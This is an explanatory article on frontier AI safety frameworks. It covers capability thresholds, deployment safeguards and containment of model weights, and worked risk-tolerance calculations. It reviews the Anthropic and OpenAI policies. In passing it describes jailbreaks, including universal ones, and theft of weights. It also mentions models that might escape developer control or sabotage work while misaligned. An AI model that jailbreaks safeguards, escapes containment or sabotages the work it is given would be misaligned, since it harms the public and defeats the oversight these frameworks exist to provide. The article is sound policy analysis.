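# Deployment safeguards for frontier AI models and the risk thresholds that trigger them

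## Frontier AI frameworks and the two kinds of safeguard they require

A frontier AI framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that handle a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. The label therefore applies to different models over time, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now.

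*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Eleven of them cover chemical or biological weapons, because a model could coach someone without specialist training through making and using one. Ten cover cyberattacks, because a model might find and exploit unknown software flaws faster or more cheaply than human attackers can. Half cover automated AI research, in which models do the work of AI researchers and their abilities could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. Fewer list loss of control, the danger that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), the South Korean company Naver and Elon Musk's xAI do, though DeepMind calls it misalignment.

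The threshold for counting an outcome as severe varies a good deal. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model (Anthropic, 2023). California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.

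A trained model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Most users don't have the weights but use an account to send requests through a website or an API (an interface through which other programs can call the model). The developer's computers then run the model and return the answers. The developer can therefore inspect or block any request or answer, close the account, or quickly change the rules.

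Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on their own machines, without an account or the developer's filters and logs. They can also train it further. The weights retain some protection because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic judged in 2023 that further training could almost certainly remove such refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost. The developer also cannot recall a copy once it is out.

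### The if-then commitment

Many of the abilities a framework should guard against do not exist yet. Demanding the heaviest safeguards for every model would cost a lot and mostly protect against abilities the models lack, but waiting until a model turns out to be dangerous may leave no time to build the safeguards. The companies therefore promised that if a model reaches a stated level of danger, they will have stated safeguards in place before going further with it. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years with its policy, gave an example from biology. Once a model knows enough to help someone create dangerous weapons, the company should bring in stricter protection, for instance against misuse and theft of the weights.

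The UK government suggested in 2023 that developers tie each threshold to specific, testable observations, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. It also conceded that the science of testing was too young to catch every risk this way. Companies also face the difficulty of specifying safeguards for models that nobody has built. Anthropic specified them only for its existing models and the level above, an approach it described as "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define each further level before training a model that would come just below it.

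In 2023, Anthropic also committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever the safeguards its models required were not ready.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should do most of their risk management before the final training run begins. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and a team facing a release date is under commercial pressure to accept weaker ones.

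### From one company's policy to legal duty

Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, with first suggesting policies of this kind. Anthropic modelled its own policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous biological materials, and called its levels AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-1 is for models that plainly cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and requires nothing. ASL-2 was for the leading models of 2023, including Anthropic's Claude 2. ASL-3 applies once access to a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or once the model shows early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Strictly speaking, an ASL is a set of safeguards, but people also use "an ASL-3 model" to mean one dangerous enough to need the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards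 in May 2025.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, due in France in February 2025.

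In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks within them. Each company was to choose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

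Ten of those sixteen companies are among the twelve whose frameworks METR counted in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two on METR's list, the coding start-up Magic and the chipmaker NVIDIA, were not original signatories. Six signatories had no framework on the list ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu.ai. The voluntary promise evidently got most of the largest American developers to publish a framework, but it was less effective elsewhere.

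In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the British government quoted the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio as saying that regulation would have to accompany the promise. California has since passed a law that requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management, then giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed the Californian model, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar demands. OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. Under the Californian law, developers still set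 their own thresholds, but they now have a legal duty to keep to them.

The companies also revise these documents often. Google DeepMind reports that its framework had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists a version 3.4 that took effect in July. Anthropic made a larger change with version 3.0, in February 2026, when it separated the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Its reason was that one company might find the highest levels impossible to meet alone.

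### Indicators, thresholds and residual risk

The vocabulary of these frameworks comes largely from ordinary risk management and can be illustrated by a riverside town with a flood barrier. A gauge upstream measures the height of the river. Its reading is a risk indicator, a measurable sign of how much danger there is. The council requires the barrier to be shut when the reading passes three metres, which is the threshold. Engineers measure how much water gets past the closed barrier, and this measurement is a control indicator, a sign of how well the protection works. The residual risk is the chance that the streets will flood anyway. All of these arrangements depend on the town's risk tolerance, which is how much flooding it has decided to accept, say one flood in a hundred years.

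Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, apply this scheme to AI. Their key risk indicators (KRIs) include a model's score on a chosen set of tasks and real-world signs such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. Their key control indicators (KCIs) measure the safeguards, for example by the number of jailbroken interactions per month. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold that the safeguards must meet once the KRI threshold is reached. The risk tolerance determines how demanding the KCI threshold has to be.

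Indicators are only proxies, so they can read low even when a model is dangerous in a way that no test covered. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to also run open-ended red-teaming, in which experts attack or probe a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for.

In most frameworks, "threshold" means a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. This is the most common kind of KRI threshold, and METR found it in nine of the twelve frameworks. Crossing one does not by itself rule out release. In the Seoul commitments, "threshold" means a level of risk that the residual risk must stay below. A company can therefore report without contradiction that its model has crossed a capability threshold and that the risk of releasing it is acceptable. Whether the second claim is credible depends on how good the safeguards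 are.

### Containment, deployment measures and assurance processes

Campos and colleagues sort those safeguards into three classes. One class, containment, is largely information security. Their examples are extreme isolation of the storage that holds the weights, strict application allow-listing (a computer runs only approved programs) and advanced programmes against insider threats (employees or other insiders who might steal or leak a model). For models that can act on their own and might escape their developer's control, containment also includes measures that confine the running model.

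Deployment measures limit the harm from using a model, whether through deliberate misuse or accidents. They include filters on API inputs and outputs, safety fine-tuning (extra training for purposes such as making a model refuse dangerous requests), and know-your-customer policies, under which a company checks who its users are.

Deployment safeguards govern what people can do with a model through the developer's service, while containment governs who can hold or run the model and what a running model can reach. Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2023 between risks from actively using a model and risks from merely possessing it. It required ASL-3 containment measures before it trained an ASL-3 model, but ASL-3 deployment measures only before it deployed one, because a thief can take a model that hasn't been released. A model may also escape on its own while it is still being tested.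 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was strengthening containment, along with monitoring and alignment, at every stage of training.

The line between containment and deployment measures is not always clear. Campos and colleagues' glossary defines containment as control over access to the AI system. Checking a customer's identity surely controls access too, yet they class it as a deployment measure. The difference is that an identity check controls who can get answers from the model, whereas containment protects its weights. Within a company, likewise, an employee who asks a model dangerous questions is misusing it, which Anthropic counted as a deployment risk, whereas one who copies the weights onto a drive has broken containment.

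METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks and measures to secure the weights in all but Naver's. It also noted that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. A filter on the company's servers has no effect on a copy of the model running somewhere else.

Assurance processes, the remaining class, are meant to provide positive evidence that a model capable of great harm will not cause it. Developers need this evidence once a model is too capable for them to argue that it is safe because it fails dangerous tasks. Campos and colleagues give two examples of possible sources. One is advanced interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, if it became good enough to detect deception reliably. The other is formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has a given property. In early 2025 they knew of no process that gave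 strong guarantees of this kind for large language models, so they instead asked developers for a credible plan to develop one, with the assumptions behind it spelled out.

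## Working out how strong a safeguard must be

A filter that stops nine in ten misuse attempts may be ample for one model and far too weak for another. Campos and colleagues propose a procedure for working out how good a model's safeguards must be, starting from how much harm society is willing to risk.

The developer sets a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability multiplied by a severity, per year. If nobody can yet quantify the severity, the developer can instead describe an event and give it a numerical probability, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then does risk modelling, which means writing out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, in steps small enough to estimate one by one. For example, a criminal group might use the model to find a software flaw, write malware that exploits it, get the malware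 into a company's network and demand a ransom. The nuclear and aviation industries do this with event trees, which follow the consequences forward from an initial fault, and fault trees, which trace a disaster back to its possible causes.

These scenarios link test scores to real-world risk. Experts could, for example, work out which hacking tasks a model would have to solve to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. The developer can use those tasks as a KRI and set a threshold on the score. The risk model then yields the matching KCI threshold, which is the weakest safeguard performance that still keeps the residual risk within the tolerance. Campos and colleagues want developers to set this threshold before choosing measures, because it gives a single number for how much those measures must achieve together.

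For deployment safeguards they suggest two KCIs. One is a model's score on a jailbreak benchmark, a standard set of attacks that a developer can run before release. The other is the number of jailbroken API interactions per month, which a developer can count only once people are using the model. The monthly count follows the actual risk more closely. If the number of attackers doubles and the same share succeeds, the count and the risk both double, but the benchmark score doesn't change. However, the count misses jailbreaks that nobody notices.

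One explicitly fictional example of a paired threshold uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Security level 3 comes from a scale by the research institute RAND that rates developers by how capable an attacker they can stop from stealing model weights. The example therefore illustrates containment, and a developer could meet the requirement in full and still let any customer with an account use the model to write malware.

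### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that people make A = 50 serious attempts a year to cause some particular catastrophe with a model's help. Without safeguards, the model adds u = 0.002 to each attempt's chance of success. The expected number of additional catastrophes is then A × u = 0.1 per year, or one every ten years. The tolerance, T, is 0.01 per year, or one every hundred years. If safeguards stop a share b of the attempts from getting the model's help, the residual risk is A × u × (1 − b). It stays within the tolerance only if

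b ≥ 1 − T / (A × u).

Here the required fraction is 1 − 0.01/0.1, so the safeguards must stop at least 90% of attempts. A more capable model with u = 0.01 has an unguarded risk of 0.5 per year, so its safeguards must stop at least 98%. Its u is five times as high, so only a fifth as many attempts may get through.

The KRI in this example would be a test score from which the risk model estimates u, and the KCI measures b. With A held fixed, a single equation links tolerance, KRI and KCI, so any two determine the third. A developer that knows T and b can solve for u. Safeguards that stop 90% are good enough up to u = 0.002, so the KRI threshold should be the test score that corresponds to that value. Campos and colleagues think developers will usually work in this direction, because they have few safeguards to choose from and can more easily vary how capable the model is.

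A developer that fixes u and b has also fixed T, even if it has never written down a tolerance. If it releases the model with u = 0.01 behind safeguards that stop 90% of attempts, it accepts 0.05 catastrophes a year, or one every twenty years.

### Deployment safeguards and containment draw on one budget

So far the calculation has assumed that the weights are safe. Suppose instead that someone steals them with a yearly probability of t = 0.02, and that a theft leads on average to L = 0.4 catastrophes. Theft then contributes t × L = 0.008 per year however good the filters are. That leaves only 0.002 of the tolerance for misuse through the developer's own service, and the condition becomes

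b ≥ 1 − (T − t × L) / (A × u).

| Added chance of success per attempt (u) | Yearly chance of theft (t) | Risk from theft (t × L) | Tolerance left for misuse | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 98% |
| 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 99.6% |
| 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.016 | none | no value is enough |

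In the last row, theft alone exceeds the tolerance, so even a perfect filter could not bring the total risk within it.

Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among different capabilities. For example, a company that concentrates on coding might allot more of it to cyberattacks. The table shows that deployment safeguards and containment share the same budget. If a developer in the third row halved the chance of theft to 0.01, the required b would fall from 98% to 94%, and its filters could let through three times as many attempts without raising the total risk. A target for deployment safeguards therefore cannot show that a model is safe enough without an estimate of how secure the weights are.

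The fourth row probably understates the risk, because L is unlikely to stay at 0.4 for a more capable model. If L rose fivefold along with u, a 2% chance of theft would contribute 0.04 a year, four times the tolerance. The tolerance would also have to cover accidents and loss of control.

### What a safeguard does to a patient attacker

The share b counts each attempt as either stopped or let through. Real attackers can try again, so a filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests may stop far fewer than 95% of determined people. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for repeated attempts by measuring the time needed to get past the safeguards. Its hypothetical developer pays a red team to get a set of harmful requests through and records how long it takes.

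Their model expresses the yearly harm as

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. Here t stands for the time an attacker puts in. The function p(t) is the chance of success after that much time, and f(t) describes how long different attackers are willing to keep going. Safeguards leave a, D and f(t) alone and delay p(t). An attacker who needs r answers and can use Q of them a day would take r/Q days with an unguarded model. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion, which the developer estimates from the red team's results. To take an invented case, 60 answers at two a day take 30 days, and if evasion adds 45 days, the attacker needs 75. Someone who would have given up after two months never gets that far.

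The share of attackers a safeguard stops depends on the attackers as well as the safeguard. The same filter stops a larger share of impatient amateurs than of people prepared to work for a year. To calculate the added risk, the developer subtracts the harm expected without the model from the harm expected with it, then compares the result with its threshold.

Safeguards can also fail partway through the year. If the filters in the worked example stop 98% of attempts for eleven months and none in the twelfth, they average just under 90%, which is no longer enough even at u = 0.002. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure by introducing a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, in the middle of a deployment. The risk rose quickly and then levelled off above where it had started. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. They call this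 a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and concede that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose each assumption cautiously. The approach also suits only slow routes to harm. Where a few answers can do great damage, an attacker may finish before the developer can react.

### Estimating attempts, uplift and harm

Records of past attacks are the natural source for A, but records of cyberattacks are poor. Attackers publish little, mostly about their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found especially little information on the number of attackers and how often each one tries. Isolating what a model contributed is harder still. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts,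 Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that public databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part. They also expect the basis for comparison to disappear, because once attackers use AI routinely, nobody will be able to observe how often attacks succeed without it.

Researchers can measure part of u directly with an uplift study, which gives a model to some participants and not to others. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory work of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The difference was not statistically significant. But for tasks done on a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that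 models can bring people with limited training up to or above expert level. An estimate of u therefore depends heavily on which step of the path a study covers. The laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since.

The remaining option is expert judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the same trial's results in advance. The median forecast for the group with language models was 27%, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) were the most accurate, with a median of 16%.

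Experts overestimated how much models would help a beginner at the bench, but they also underestimated how well models would do on a test. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Most participants thought that no model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

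Even a good measurement of skill does not translate directly into u. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a later trial in which models raised novices' success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%. The median forecast for the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak only roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. A would-be attacker needs much more than laboratory skill, and most people who acquire the skill do not want to hurt anyone.

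### A quantitative model of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate all these quantities together for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Multiplying these gives the expected yearly loss in dollars. To estimate the probability of success, they divided attacks into stages, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it, drawing on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the model multiplies the stages' probabilities, each conditional on success at the stage before.

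The researchers first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to build a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from Cybench or from BountyBench, a test that uses 40 real software flaws. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion between them. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with a range and a confidence level for each. This was too slow to repeat for all nine scenarios, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the role of five different experts, to produce the other estimates, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Finally, the researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each estimated range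 and collects the results.

The best models of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, partly because the AI estimators predicted that current tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's. A model able to solve every task in both tests would raise the expected losses significantly further.

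The figures are uncertain. In the scenario that both groups assessed, human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the AI estimators did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the AI estimators put quantities such as the number of attackers up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed most with one another about quantities. This suggests that A and L may be harder to estimate than u, although Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits how much estimates of them can vary. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

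The study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, so it estimates the risk without safeguards, equivalent to A × u in the worked example. A developer would still have to estimate b, the share of attempts that safeguards stop, which is difficult to measure.

### How far the uncertainty moves the requirement

Estimates of bioterrorism risk show how such uncertainty affects how strong a safeguard must be. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled epidemics caused by lone attackers or very small groups. He multiplied estimates of how many people have the relevant training, how many could make a virus, how many would evade detection, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He then assumed that AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates synthesise a virus as complex as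 influenza and also produced satisfactory attack plans. The estimated yearly probability of an epidemic rose from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%). Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

Suppose a regulator tolerated an added risk of 0.1 percentage points a year, a figure invented here for illustration. On Righetti's central estimates, AI adds 0.85 points, so safeguards would have to remove about 88% of the added risk. The difference between the lower ends of his two ranges gives a requirement of about 23%, and the difference between the upper ends gives about 99%. This method is crude, but it shows that the same evidence is compatible with needing a fairly weak safeguard or one that hardly ever fails.

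Experts think safeguards could achieve reductions of roughly this size. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey by Williams and colleagues, gives a median yearly risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With protective measures in place, the median fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline of 0.3%, which would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This forecast covers several measures together. Companies would keep their weights closed and protect their models against jailbreaks, and the law would require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The forecast doesn't isolate the effect of jailbreak protection.

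### Numbers or words

With uncertainty this wide, it is reasonable to ask whether developers should calculate how strong a safeguard must be at all. Most company thresholds describe, in words, a dangerous ability or a catastrophe to avoid. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) observes that these descriptions are only implicitly connected to likelihood and severity.

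There are good reasons for describing risk in words rather than numbers. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do the same for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment. A risk total that covers only the modelled paths to harm may therefore look more complete than it is. Righetti notes that many terrorism specialists prefer "semi-quantitative" analysis because attacks are too rare to rely on statistics alone. There is also a moral objection to setting an acceptable level for some harms. Under the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, certain risks are intolerable outright, and campaigners for AI "red lines" want the same approach for some uses or abilities of AI.

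The argument for numerical thresholds is that a verbal threshold cannot show whether a safeguard is good enough. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numbers make mistakes easier to find. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to disprove, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its builders know the model needs fixing. Numbers also show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "severe" may differ a hundredfold about how many attackers exist, and neither will notice until they write their estimates down. A company that uses verbal thresholds still accepts some level of remaining risk when it releases a model with a given set of safeguards, even if it never estimates that level.

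Rough numbers may be enough for much of this work. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts risks into broad bands instead of assigning exact probabilities. In the worked example, which assumes no risk of theft, an unguarded risk of 0.1 per year requires safeguards that stop 90% of attempts, a risk of 1 requires 99%, and a risk of 10 requires 99.9%. A developer can therefore work out roughly which class of safeguard it needs from an estimate that is right to within a factor of ten. Present methods seem able to produce such estimates for the better-studied scenarios, though they could not justify choosing 93% over 90%. Such estimates can be combined with outright prohibitions on outcomes that nobody should trade against anything else.

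### Who should set the tolerance

Better data would narrow the estimates of A, u and L, but T is a choice about how much danger to accept. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should make that choice through democratic processes, as they do in other dangerous industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires manufacturers to design aircraft so that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A strong reason not to leave the choice to AI developers is that they earn the revenue from a release, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in it.

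Regulators have not yet set a tolerance for catastrophic risk. California's law defines how severe a catastrophe must be to count, but a tolerance also needs a maximum probability. Jackson and colleagues find that the European and Californian rules require risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The European code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts do not agree on what that is. A regulator that set a number today would also struggle to check whether anyone complied.

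Campos and colleagues want developers to fill the gap for now by publishing their own tolerances, after consulting the public, and justifying any departure from other industries' norms. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company frameworks against criteria based on this method, and all twelve scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. They argue that a written tolerance would at least let outsiders see when a company relaxes it. They also found that several companies judge their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

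Setting risk tolerances company by company has a further weakness, because the public bears the sum of the risks. If ten developers each kept to one expected catastrophe per hundred years, and their risks added up, the public would face one every ten years on average. Someone with authority over all ten would have to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among them.

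## How company frameworks pair thresholds with deployment safeguards

A developer can specify how strong a safeguard must be in two ways. It can list controls, such as a filter on requests or limits on which staff can reach the weights, and check that each is in place. Or it can state an outcome, such as no significant increase in the chance of a catastrophe, and argue that its measures achieve it. Campos and colleagues propose KCI thresholds that are numerical outcomes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use a mixture of lists and outcomes, and none sets a numerical requirement for how well a deployment safeguard must work.

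### Anthropic's move away from fixed lists

Anthropic's 2023 policy attached a list of measures to each AI Safety Level (ASL). The changelog in version 3.4 of that policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), records how the company gave up this design in stages. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term for groups of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds determining which group a model needed. It also rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to describe what the safeguards had to achieve, with less detail about how. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

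Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework went furthest. The company still uses ASLs to name its current safeguards, but no longer to specify what future models will need, because it had found lists of controls for those models "overly rigid". It prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its models, and which attackers that argument must cover.

Besides being rigid, the policy left ASL-4 and everything above it largely undefined, and Anthropic came to fear that no company could meet these stricter levels alone. RAND, for example, considers it currently impossible to reach its security level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Anthropic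 had also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's own history, however, gives a good reason to prefer the older design, in which requirements are written in advance. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, to comply with its ASL-3 deployment standard. The standard gave staff a target they could not adjust to suit a release date, whereas an argument written shortly before release is easier to fit around whatever safeguards exist.

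Two newer documents are meant to keep up some of that pressure. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the current safeguards and assess the remaining risk. Once a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow that description or report the change. Much of the detail once in the policy has therefore moved into reports that Anthropic writes after choosing its safeguards.

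Anthropic acknowledges that relying on arguments has another drawback, since developers may disagree widely about what makes a good one. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision in most cases.

### The row on known chemical and biological weapons

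Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has a table covering four dangers, which pairs each capability threshold with Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for the whole industry. One threshold concerns "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning those that people already know how to make. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy attaches no test score to these criteria. It also drops the figures for deaths and dollars that Anthropic had in mind in 2023, and now defines "catastrophic risk" in general terms as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

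For such models, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, exemptions from those classifiers for trusted users, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and intelligence about attackers. The row mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls" for containment and links to a fuller account.

One item on the list has a performance standard. The classifiers must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trained using a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. This standard prevents the protection from getting worse, but doesn't require it to improve as models become more dangerous. If a new model added five times as much to each attacker's chance of success as the old one did, equally robust classifiers would meet the standard and still leave five times the residual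 risk.

The recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using its products or by stealing its weights. This outcome-based standard covers both routes, so it limits the combined risk left by deployment safeguards and containment. Anthropic expects the argument to need restrictions on the model's behaviour or quick detection of misuse, along with evidence that jailbreaks cannot "reliably, sustainably" get around them. The word "sustainably" means that a developer could meet the standard even if a jailbreak worked for a day, provided it noticed and closed the gap.

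The recommended containment is limited to precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over which outside software staff can install. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It reasoned that the danger in its scenario comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft. The argument is reasonable while jailbreaks are fairly common, but it weakens as filters improve, since theft then accounts for more of the remaining risk, and a thief who publishes the weights does damage that the developer cannot patch.

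Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons continuously, though it won't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. It doesn't say it expects to do the same for novel weapons, the next danger in the table. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world able to design a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends safeguards that make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably, and security at roughly RAND's level 4, which is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations. Its own plan is to advise governments on detecting and responding to such threats, and to apply protections to a wider range of uses than for known weapons, but the minimum strength it promises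 is still ASL-3.

One of the remaining two rows covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which might sabotage the work people rely on them for. The other covers the automation of research. Cyberattacks have no row, although the research row includes a recommendation that would cover them: no user, even one backed by a leading state, should become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe of any kind. But that row applies only once models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or once AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Expert hacking ability alone would therefore not take a model across any threshold in the table. Anthropic may well have strong safeguards against hacking, since it deals with other harms through its usage policy and with legal duties through a separate compliance framework, but its scaling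 policy doesn't tie those safeguards to a threshold.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it could open up new ones.

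In biology, a model is rated High if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. It is rated Critical if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer and produce a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement.

The cybersecurity thresholds follow the same pattern. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the two ways a model can be Critical. The model can either find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a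 new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The two levels also differ in when the safeguards must be ready. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development too, because a model that can attack well-protected systems by itself, for example, could do serious damage from inside the laboratory before release. Even a model that is only High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misaligned actions before employees use it on a large scale.

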